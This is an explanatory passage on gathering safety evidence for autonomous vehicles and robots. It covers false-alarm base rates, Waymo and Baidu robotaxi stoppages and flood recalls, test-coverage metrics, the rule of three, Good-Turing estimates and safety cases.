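Suppose the detector makes one judgement per minute of driving and visibility is degraded in one minute out of 1,000. In 100,000 minutes there are 100 degraded minutes and 99,900 normal ones. A detector that recognises 95 per cent of the degraded minutes and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the normal ones produces 95 real alarms and 999 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in ten is real. In general,

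share of alarms that are real = *ps* ÷ [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

where *p* is the share of time in degraded conditions, *s* the share of degraded minutes detected and *f* the false-alarm rate. Here are three cases:

| Detector and place | Degraded minutes missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, degraded 0.1% of the time | 5 of 100 | 999 | 9% |
| Strict (*s* = 80%, *f* = 0.1%), same place | 20 of 100 | 100 | 44% |
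| Sensitive, degraded 10% of the time | 500 of 10,000 | 900 | 91% |

The stricter threshold removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but misses four times as much fog. The last row shows the first detector on a foggy coast, where most of its alarms are real. On a test track where half the runs take place in fog, 99 per cent of its alarms would be real. Track tests can measure missed fog, but testers also need long, ordinary drives to measure how often the alarm goes off when there is no fog.

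With the first detector, a robotaxi that drives 16 hours a day would have nearly ten false alarms daily. Stopping on a motorway for each one would create a new danger, while a driver who only heard a chime each time would soon learn to ignore it. Waymo's earlier cars stopped in traffic for small puddles, while later ones sometimes entered flooded roads. SFist suspects an overcorrection of this kind, but the link is a guess.

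In 2024, Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less intrusive by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it did this and whether it studied the effect on drivers' ability to respond. It has also asked for the counts of correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and cases where the system correctly gave no alarm, the thresholds behind them, and any change that reduced false braking but increased misses. NHTSA is right to request all of these figures, because a company that reports only a fall in false alarms may simply have raised the threshold.

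A common way to reduce false alarms is to require several positive checks in a row. Three checks half a second apart add a second to the detection time, which at 30 metres per second is another 30 metres driven too fast. Repeating the check may also prevent fewer false alarms than expected, because their causes tend to persist. A pale, featureless wall that triggers a false detection once will probably trigger another half a second later.

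A graded response works better. At a low level of suspicion, the robot can slow a little and leave a larger gap, which does little harm if the alarm is false. It stops only when the evidence is strong. Testers have to check both thresholds and confirm that the first response slows the robot enough to stay within its speed budget while it waits for better evidence.

### When stopping is the hazard

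On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day. In some cases, though, a car requests confirmation from remote staff before proceeding and waits at the junction for an answer.

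One such request is harmless because the staff usually answer promptly, but that evening a great many cars sent requests at once. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo (2026) said that requests rose well above normal at about 5 pm and that answers took longer than usual. It suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help.

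A queue of this kind grows quickly once demand exceeds capacity. As an invented example, suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. They can keep up with 15 requests a minute. If a power cut doubles that to 30, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait ten minutes for an answer. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote workers it has for each car, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

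The stopped cars got in the way of people handling the emergency. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency wrote on behalf of its emergency services too, gives three cases from fire department records:

- A Waymo blocked traffic at the burning substation, and firefighters had to spend time moving it so that more crews could get in.
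- A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on the way to a working fire, and a dispatcher who rang Waymo to have it removed was left on hold.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo told supervisors that the surge in requests from the cars had also delayed its answers on the hotline. The same surge therefore stranded the cars and slowed the service meant to clear them away, which is a common-cause failure in the support system rather than the sensors.

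The city and the company disagree about how serious the episode was. Waymo says that more than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, that some had other causes such as heavy traffic, and that no safety or reliability issue needs attention in the CPUC's proceeding. But the 96 per cent figure doesn't reflect how long the stops lasted, so a car that blocked a lane for half an hour and then drove off counts as a success. SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six a week earlier. It concedes that its records can't cleanly separate the cars' effect from the power cut's, and says they omit many cases. Waymo has the data to settle this, but declined to tell supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic.

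The ambulance example seems enough to show that a stationary car can be dangerous. A test of one Waymo at one junction with dark signals would have passed if somebody had answered the car's request. The failure appears only when testers simulate a whole fleet with a limited number of remote workers. They could vary the number of dark signals and workers, record the longest wait, and add a run in which nobody answers.

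Waymo has since introduced an internal alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights. This should work for another power cut, but the cars now cross some junctions without a check that Waymo originally considered prudent. The change also covers only questions about dark signals. An earthquake could raise different questions, such as whether a cracked road is passable, and could take down the mobile network that carries the message about the blackout.

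A more abrupt stop occurred in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when more than 100 robotaxis belonging to the technology company Baidu halted because of what police called a "system malfunction". Some passengers were afraid to get out because their cars stood in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Police reported no injuries.

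凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stoppage of Baidu's cars in Wuhan to a lost connection with the company's cloud computers, which triggered the cars' minimal-risk strategy and made them stop where they were. Baidu has not confirmed this explanation. The article also reports several rear-end collisions. When service resumed in a few outer districts in August, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had repaired, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

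### What a minimal risk condition has to include

The pass criterion has to include where the robot stops and for how long. EU rules require a minimal risk condition, and a tester who accepted any standstill as meeting that requirement would have passed the cars that stopped in the middle lane in Wuhan. A car might be required to stop outside the traffic lanes whenever it can still steer and reach a free space. If it has to stop in a lane, testers can set a maximum time before it moves or somebody moves it.

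The final draft of China's mandatory safety standard for automated driving, according to 凤凰网, requires the vehicle to carry out a reasonable control strategy with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. China published what appears to be the finished version, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Testers can check this requirement cheaply by cutting the car's data link at the worst moment, for example in the middle lane of a ring road, and seeing whether it still reaches the side of the road.

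California requires companies to report long stops. A 2024 CPUC decision defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help. The definition is only for reporting and doesn't limit how long a car may block a street. Waymo claims confidentiality for the figures in its regular reports. The regulator has also begun to ask about preparations. At its staff's request, Waymo submitted more information in May 2026 on rider safety during operational disruptions (CPUC, 2026).

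San Francisco wants the state to go further and require emergency plans that grow with the fleet. Companies would consult the city's emergency services about the plans, then test them in tabletop exercises and, on request, on real streets. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand "some sort of proof" that the cars can cope with an earthquake (Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). A company can simulate some of an earthquake's effects on its whole fleet by removing the data link, the traffic lights and most of its remote staff, then count the cars that end up blocking a road.

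## What coverage figures and passed tests can support

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour (64 km/h). Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed and drove in. Waymo recalled the software on 3,791 vehicles. According to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the cars "may slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* links the recall to an incident in San Antonio, Texas. The flood swept that car away, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*.

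The car's perception had worked, so a test of whether it could detect standing water would have passed. The recall report doesn't describe the tests that Waymo had run. An invented suite of three tests shows how engineers could cover both water and speed and still miss the problem:

| Test | Water on the road | Speed limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 40 mph | Drives on: pass |
| 2 | Shallow puddle | 30 mph | Slows and drives through: pass |
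| 3 | Impassable flood | 20 mph | Stops: pass |

Each level of each factor appears once, so the suite covers 100 per cent of single values. But it includes only three of the nine pairs, and leaves out an impassable flood on a 40 mph road. A pairwise suite would need nine tests and would include that pair. The car in San Antonio would still have passed if the test required it only to recognise the water and slow down, so the pass criterion must require a stop before the water.

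### From the recall to the San Francisco floods

On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain (ODD) as an interim remedy. It changed its maps and tightened its weather controls to keep the cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. On 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) still listed the final remedy as under development.

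Narrowing an operational design domain (ODD) can improve a coverage figure without any new tests. Suppose engineers have divided a self-driving car's ODD into 200 combinations of conditions and tested 180 of them, or 90 per cent. If they then exclude ten untested combinations that involve floods, the figure rises to 180 ÷ 190, or about 95 per cent. Excluding them is fair only if the company can keep its cars out of floods.

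Waymo robotaxis got stuck in flash floods in Atlanta on 20 May. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the streets had flooded before any flash flood advisory went out (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). One of the paper's videographers got stuck three times on one trip. By her account, the car drove into one flooded road at normal speed, and staff had to reverse it out of the water the other two times. Quartz (2026) reports that an empty Waymo entered another flooded road and stood there for about an hour. Waymo did not answer the Atlanta paper's question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main. Weather-based controls would not help with those, so a test suite should include a flood that arrives without a warning.

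The next big test was a storm that flooded San Francisco on 18 November 2026. Waymo had watched the storm approach for hours and reduced its fleet, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). It suspended service at around 11 am, but by then cars were blocking flooded streets at two places identified in CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. The mayor counted at least five stuck cars. One passenger sat at a flooded junction for half an hour before remote staff moved her car to the right-hand lane.

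This may have been a different defect. The recall concerned cars that drive into deep water on faster roads, whereas several of the San Francisco cars were standing at city junctions. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes them as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water, but inability and unwillingness are different failures. In early May, a car in Austin had appeared unwilling when it stopped at water that human drivers in the next lane were crossing without trouble. As with fog alarms, greater caution can keep cars out of floods but make them stop at passable water more often, so testers should count both kinds of failure.

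Waymo paused the service again from 4 am on 23 November, this time before the storms arrived. It said it wanted to keep routes clear for emergency crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The decision seems right, but it means Waymo's mileage will include very little driving in the worst rain, which limits its use as evidence.

### A share of what?

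Every coverage percentage has a denominator, and four quite different ones are in use:

| Figure | A share of what | What 100 per cent leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ODD coverage | The bins into which engineers have divided the ODD | Whether one test per bin is enough, and what varies inside a bin |
| t-way coverage | All combinations of values of any *t* listed factors | Larger combinations and unlisted factors |
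| Scenario coverage | The scenarios in a catalogue | Everything missing from the catalogue |
| Neuron coverage | The neurons in a trained network | Whether the network's answers were right |

An operational design domain (ODD) bin might be "moderate rain, night, side-road crossing". In a coverage figure, a bin with one clean test counts as much as a bin with a thousand, and engineers can fill bins faster by making them larger. A bin for "standing water", for example, would contain both a puddle and the San Antonio flood.

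Scenario coverage, given as a percentage, falls when engineers discover new scenarios and add them to the catalogue. The computer-vision checklist by Zendel and colleagues grew from 947 entries to about 1,500. A team that had tested all 947 would have seen its coverage fall from 100 to about 63 per cent, although its robot was no less safe. A manager who rewards a high percentage therefore discourages people from adding to the list. It is better to publish the number of scenarios tested and the size of the catalogue, with the date of each.

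### Counting neurons

Neuron coverage is an attempt to measure how much of a network a test suite exercises. A neuron is one small calculation in the network. It counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = activated neurons ÷ all neurons

*DeepXplore* (2017) argued for this measure by comparing it with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. A few inputs ran every line of code for all the networks in the study but activated fewer than 34 per cent of the neurons. Inputs from different classes also tended to activate more distinct neurons than inputs from the same class, so the measure reflects some of the variety in a test suite. A high score is hard to reach, though. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated between 57.7 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three networks.

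A neuron can be active while the network gives the wrong answer, so several experiments have examined whether raising neuron coverage helps testers find faults. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated and extended one of these experiments with nine models and four sets of images. They compared two ways of generating difficult images. A coverage-driven program alters images, for example by rotating or blurring them, to try to raise coverage. A gradient-based program uses the network's weights to calculate which small pixel changes will increase its error.

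The gradient-based programs found more failures. Yang and colleagues also retrained networks on two groups of altered images, those that had raised coverage and those that hadn't, and found no significant difference in the quality of the retrained networks. They cite an experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues in which rewarding a gradient-based method for higher coverage made it worse at finding failures. *D-Score* (2023) similarly summarises earlier evaluations as showing that higher neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural test images.

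One result is more favourable to coverage-driven testing. Yang and colleagues found that training a network on the failures from one type of program, coverage-driven or gradient-based, did not repair the failures found by the other. The coverage-driven program therefore found some problems that training on the gradient-based failures would not have fixed. All these experiments used image classifiers, mostly on artificially altered images, so they are only indirect evidence about a robot in fog. But they are a good reason not to accept a neuron-coverage percentage as evidence of safety.

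Newer measures also have problems. Neural Coverage (NLC), from 2023, has no threshold and measures how widely neurons' outputs vary, individually and together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one neuron. Two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the larger suite gets a lower coverage score.

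NLC's developers proposed ignoring any test that doesn't raise the score, but the final score then depends on the order of the tests. It is 62.5 if the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 run first and 100 if they run last. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower the score by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so nobody can turn it into a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues accept that it can still help guide programs that generate tests.

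### What a clean run supports

Coverage figures measure what a team has tested, not how often the robot fails. A robot that passes every trial has an observed failure rate of zero, but its true rate could be higher. A simple formula gives an upper limit on the true rate.

Suppose the robot fails in a share *p* of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

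(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the delivery robot stops for a pedestrian in all of 300 random encounters, the bound on its failure rate is 1 per cent. A robot with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of stopping every time. The probability that the robot's rate is below 1 per cent also depends on how safe it was likely to be before the tests, so it isn't necessarily 95 per cent. If the robot fails once in the 300 encounters, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ 300, or 1.6 per cent.

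Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, applied the same arithmetic to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car's rate is no higher, a company would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

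Less serious crashes are more frequent, so a company needs fewer miles to measure them. If human drivers have a certain type of crash once in a million miles, three million miles without one are enough to show that a car does no worse. Waymo bases its claim to be 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians on data from 170 million driverless miles. This is strong evidence about average performance, but most of those miles were presumably in ordinary conditions.

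### How many of the miles were foggy

If, for illustration, 0.5 per cent of Waymo's 170 million miles were in fog, only 850,000 miles would be direct evidence about fog. If the cars had no serious crashes in those miles, the 95 per cent upper bound on the serious crash rate in fog would be one in about 283,000 miles. The fleet would have to drive 55 billion miles in total to reach RAND's 275 million miles in fog alone.

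The average can also hide a large difference between conditions. A car might crash once in a million miles in clear weather and once in 50,000 miles in fog, which is 20 times as often. If it drove 170 million miles, about 850,000 of them in fog, it would have about 169 crashes in clear weather and 17 in fog. The total of 186 is only about 10 per cent more than if fog made no difference, so few readers of the overall rate would suspect a problem.

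Fog is a broad category. If one foggy mile in 100 were on an unlit road with visibility below 50 metres, the 850,000 foggy miles would include 8,500 such miles. Each further condition leaves fewer miles to draw evidence from, which is another reason for companies to publish their miles and crashes separately for each kind of weather.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

A test team can estimate how often it will meet new kinds of event, even though it can't describe them. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on codebreaking during the Second World War. Good published it in 1953. It needs only two numbers: the total number of observations, *N*, and the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, *N*₁:

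chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ *N*₁ ÷ *N*

Suppose the delivery robot's engineers have classified 10,000 unusual encounters, and 40 kinds appear only once. The estimated chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a new kind is 40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4 per cent. If the engineers took each encounter out of the log in turn and looked for another of its kind, they would find no match for exactly 40. So 0.4 per cent of the encounters would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. If the fleet logs 500 unusual encounters a day, the engineers can expect about two a day of a kind they haven't seen before.

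The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the observations are independent and that the next one comes from the same mix of situations as the earlier ones. If the fleet moves from Arizona to Michigan, the old estimate no longer applies. The method also assumes that engineers recognise a new kind of situation when they see one. If the robot drives past a closure sign without reacting, engineers may never log the encounter.

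The estimate also depends on how the team defines a "kind". If a mirrored door, a polished shop front and a reflecting puddle have each appeared once, they add three to *N*₁. If an engineer groups them as "reflective surface", they become one kind that has appeared three times, and the estimate falls from 0.40 to 0.37 per cent. The team should therefore fix its categories before it counts. The estimate doesn't account for harm, so the next new kind might be as harmless as an unusual hat or it might be a fatal hazard.

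### Koopman's heavy tail

Philip Koopman argues that surprises may follow a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which a large share of the total risk comes from a huge number of kinds of surprise that are each extremely rare. If so, finding surprises and fixing them one by one hardly reduces the risk from those that haven't yet turned up.

Two imaginary cities show the difference. In both, the robot has a 0.4 per cent chance of meeting a new kind of event at its next unusual encounter:

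| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds not yet seen | 40 | 40,000 |
| Chance of each, per encounter | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance that the next encounter is new | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| The same chance after 50,000 more encounters | About 0.003% | About 0.398% |

After 50,000 more encounters, the engineers in City A will have seen nearly all the remaining kinds. Those in City B will have found and perhaps fixed about 200 new problems, but their next encounter will be almost as likely to be new as before. The Good-Turing estimate is correct in both cities at the start, but engineers can't assume that it will fall quickly with more testing.

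Engineers can get a hint of which city they are in by counting the kinds that have appeared exactly twice. If all the rare kinds in City A are equally common, the first 10,000 encounters should include about 20 such kinds, along with the 40 seen once. In City B there should be almost none. Real streets will have a mixture of both, and a small number of kinds seen twice is a weak basis for a forecast. A more direct check is to plot the number of new kinds per 10,000 encounters over time. If the line stays level for a year while the fleet, the area and the categories stay the same, the team shouldn't rely on a list of known events for safety. It needs responses that work without identifying the event, such as slowing down when the camera and lidar disagree.

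Koopman's argument doesn't establish how heavy the tail is for any particular robot. A slow inspection robot in one factory may well resemble City A, because only a limited range of things can happen there. A robotaxi service that keeps expanding to new cities is more likely to resemble City B.

### When the bound doesn't apply

The rule of three assumes that each trial is a random draw from the robot's real operation, but the tests in a covering array are not random draws. If a robot passes all 24 tests of a pairwise suite, the formula gives an upper bound of about 12 per cent on its failure rate, but this bound does not apply to real operation. Tests from a guided search have the same problem unless engineers correct for it with importance sampling.

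The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a team counts 3,000 clean encounters in fog, but they come from 30 drives with 100 encounters each. Encounters on one drive share the same fog, street and sensor dirt. A common rough correction is

effective number of trials = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how alike their results are. With *ρ* = 0.5, the 3,000 encounters are worth about 59 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1 to about 5 per cent. The team can't estimate *ρ* from a record with no failures, so it should show the bound for several values. In the worst case, *ρ* = 1, it has only 30 trials and a bound of about 10 per cent.

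Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so when five get stuck in one storm, their failures have a common cause. A thousand cars driving well on a dry day provide little evidence about how they would drive in a flood. In simulation, repeating a run with the same random numbers provides no new evidence.

The third assumption is that the robot stays the same. Strictly, the count of clean trials restarts at zero whenever the software changes. The update that preceded the MK30 crashes is a reason to apply this rule even to small repairs. At the pace of RAND's imaginary fleet, a company that updates its cars every month could never collect 275 million miles on one version.

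Another Waymo recall shows why test evidence has to be renewed when the software changes. In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that could let a car set off again while a school bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). All the affected cars had already received an update. In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether that update had failed. Most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

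The other case began on 18 May 2026, when seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into motorway lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. By 29 June, all of Waymo's driverless cars had new software meant to correct both problems. In November, Waymo filed another recall because a car might enter a closed motorway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo says this happens in unusual circumstances and reported no collisions or injuries. The two recalls may have different causes, but replaying the May incidents alone would not have been enough to find the problem that led to the November recall.

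### Starting from more than zero

The strict view is weak because it ignores what engineers usually know about a robot before its first test. A version that differs from the previous one by one line of code, for example, is rarely as uncertain as a completely new machine. Bayesian methods can include such knowledge by starting with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updating it with the test results. But a full prior requires a judgment about how likely every possible rate is, and an optimistic prior can affect the result more than the tests do.

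*Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and other researchers in London developed, asks for less. The assessor makes one limited statement, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that this robot fails in no more than one encounter in 100,000". The method then finds the least favourable prior that fits the statement. Suppose the robot only has to fail in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. The worst case puts the 90 per cent exactly at one in 100,000 and the other 10 per cent just above one in 1,000. After *n* clean trials, the confidence that the robot meets the target is at least

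*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ ÷ [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

where *θ* is the initial confidence, *ε* the rate in the assessor's statement and *p* the target. This is how many clean trials the robot needs for a final confidence of 95 per cent:

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 750 |
| 70% | About 2,120 |
| 50% | About 2,970 |

The rule of three would require about 3,000 trials. An assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence needs only a quarter as many, while one who starts with 50 per cent needs almost all of them. The method shows exactly how much of the final confidence came from the initial confidence, but not whether the initial confidence was justified. The 90 per cent therefore needs its own evidence, such as the record of earlier versions or a thorough analysis of the change. The trials still have to be independent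 and representative.

### Evidence after an update

A regression suite is a set of existing tests that engineers rerun after every change. It checks that known problems haven't come back, and it is the natural place to add a test for every failure from the field. Passing the suite is, by itself, weak evidence about new problems, because developers have been fixing the software against those same tests.

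Engineers can get stronger evidence by running the old and new versions on a fresh random sample of, say, 2,000 closed-loop scenarios from recent operation. If the new version never fails where the old one passed, the rule of three implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that the update causes a new failure in at most 0.15 per cent of such scenarios. The old version's record can then still provide some evidence about the new version. However, the comparison depends on the simulator and doesn't cover conditions missing from the sample, such as floods if the scenarios come from a dry summer.

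Field monitoring can find problems that tests missed, and with a large fleet it finds common ones quickly. Waymo says it provides over half a million trips a week. At that rate, a failure that happens once in 100,000 trips would appear about five times a week, while one that happens once in 100 million would take nearly four years to appear on average. In the construction-zone case, Waymo's safety committee reviewed individual events and restricted motorway driving before the recall. The monitoring worked, but it began after cars had driven into the zones. Monitoring is a backup for testing, and a company needs to decide beforehand which events will make it stop operating.

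### Putting the evidence together

Since each kind of evidence has gaps, many engineers combine them in a *safety case*, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, takes this approach. For the delivery robot in fog, part of the argument might look like this:

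| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot recognises fog thicker than its ODD allows | Runs in a fog chamber beside a visibility meter | Natural fog is patchy |
| It detects people far enough away to stop | Detection distances for dummies in several postures | Real coats and postures vary more |
| It stops in a safe place | Closed-loop tests, including some halfway across a road | The simulator may leave out parked cars |
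| An update hasn't made it worse | A regression suite and a fresh random sample | The sample may contain little fog |
| The company will notice if a claim is wrong | Logs of near misses and rules for suspending service | The robot may not record people it never detected |

The third column is the most valuable because it shows the gaps and lets a reviewer check whether the same gap affects several rows. If the simulator draws fog badly, for example, every row that relies on simulated fog becomes weaker, and five pieces of evidence may be worth only two.

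Safety cases have also failed badly. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed serious dangers and that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A company that writes its own safety case has the same temptation to assume its robot is safe, and a commercial interest in reaching that conclusion. Independent reviewers should therefore have access to the raw results and be free to add tests.

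### Two coverage statements

Here are two statements that an imaginary company might make about the delivery robot. The left-hand one resembles a press release, and the right-hand one gives a reviewer something to check:

| | Indefensible | Defensible |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "We have covered 100 per cent of edge cases." | "Our 24 tests cover all 720 pairs of values of ten listed factors, at four levels each, and at most 37.5 per cent of the triples." |
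| Pass criterion | "The robot detected the hazard every time." | "The robot stopped at least 30 centimetres from the dummy and stayed there until the path was clear." |
| Failure rate | "Zero collisions in 600 tests prove that it is safe in fog." | "We drew 600 separate fog encounters at random from a year of local records and simulated them. Version 13 hit nobody. If the encounters are independent and the simulator is accurate, the collision rate is below 0.5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence." |
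| Gaps | "It is ready for any weather." | "We have not tested lying snow or standing water. We suspend service when either is forecast, but we don't know whether the robot would recognise an unexpected flood." |
| Validity | None given | "These results apply to version 13 with its present sensors. After any change, we repeat the suite and draw new encounters." |

The defensible statement might still be a good reason to keep the robot indoors, because the results are consistent with a collision rate just below 0.5 per cent. At that rate, a fleet that meets 1,000 people a day in fog would hit nearly five of them daily. To lower the bound to one collision in 365 such days, the company would need about 1.1 million encounters without a collision, instead of 600.
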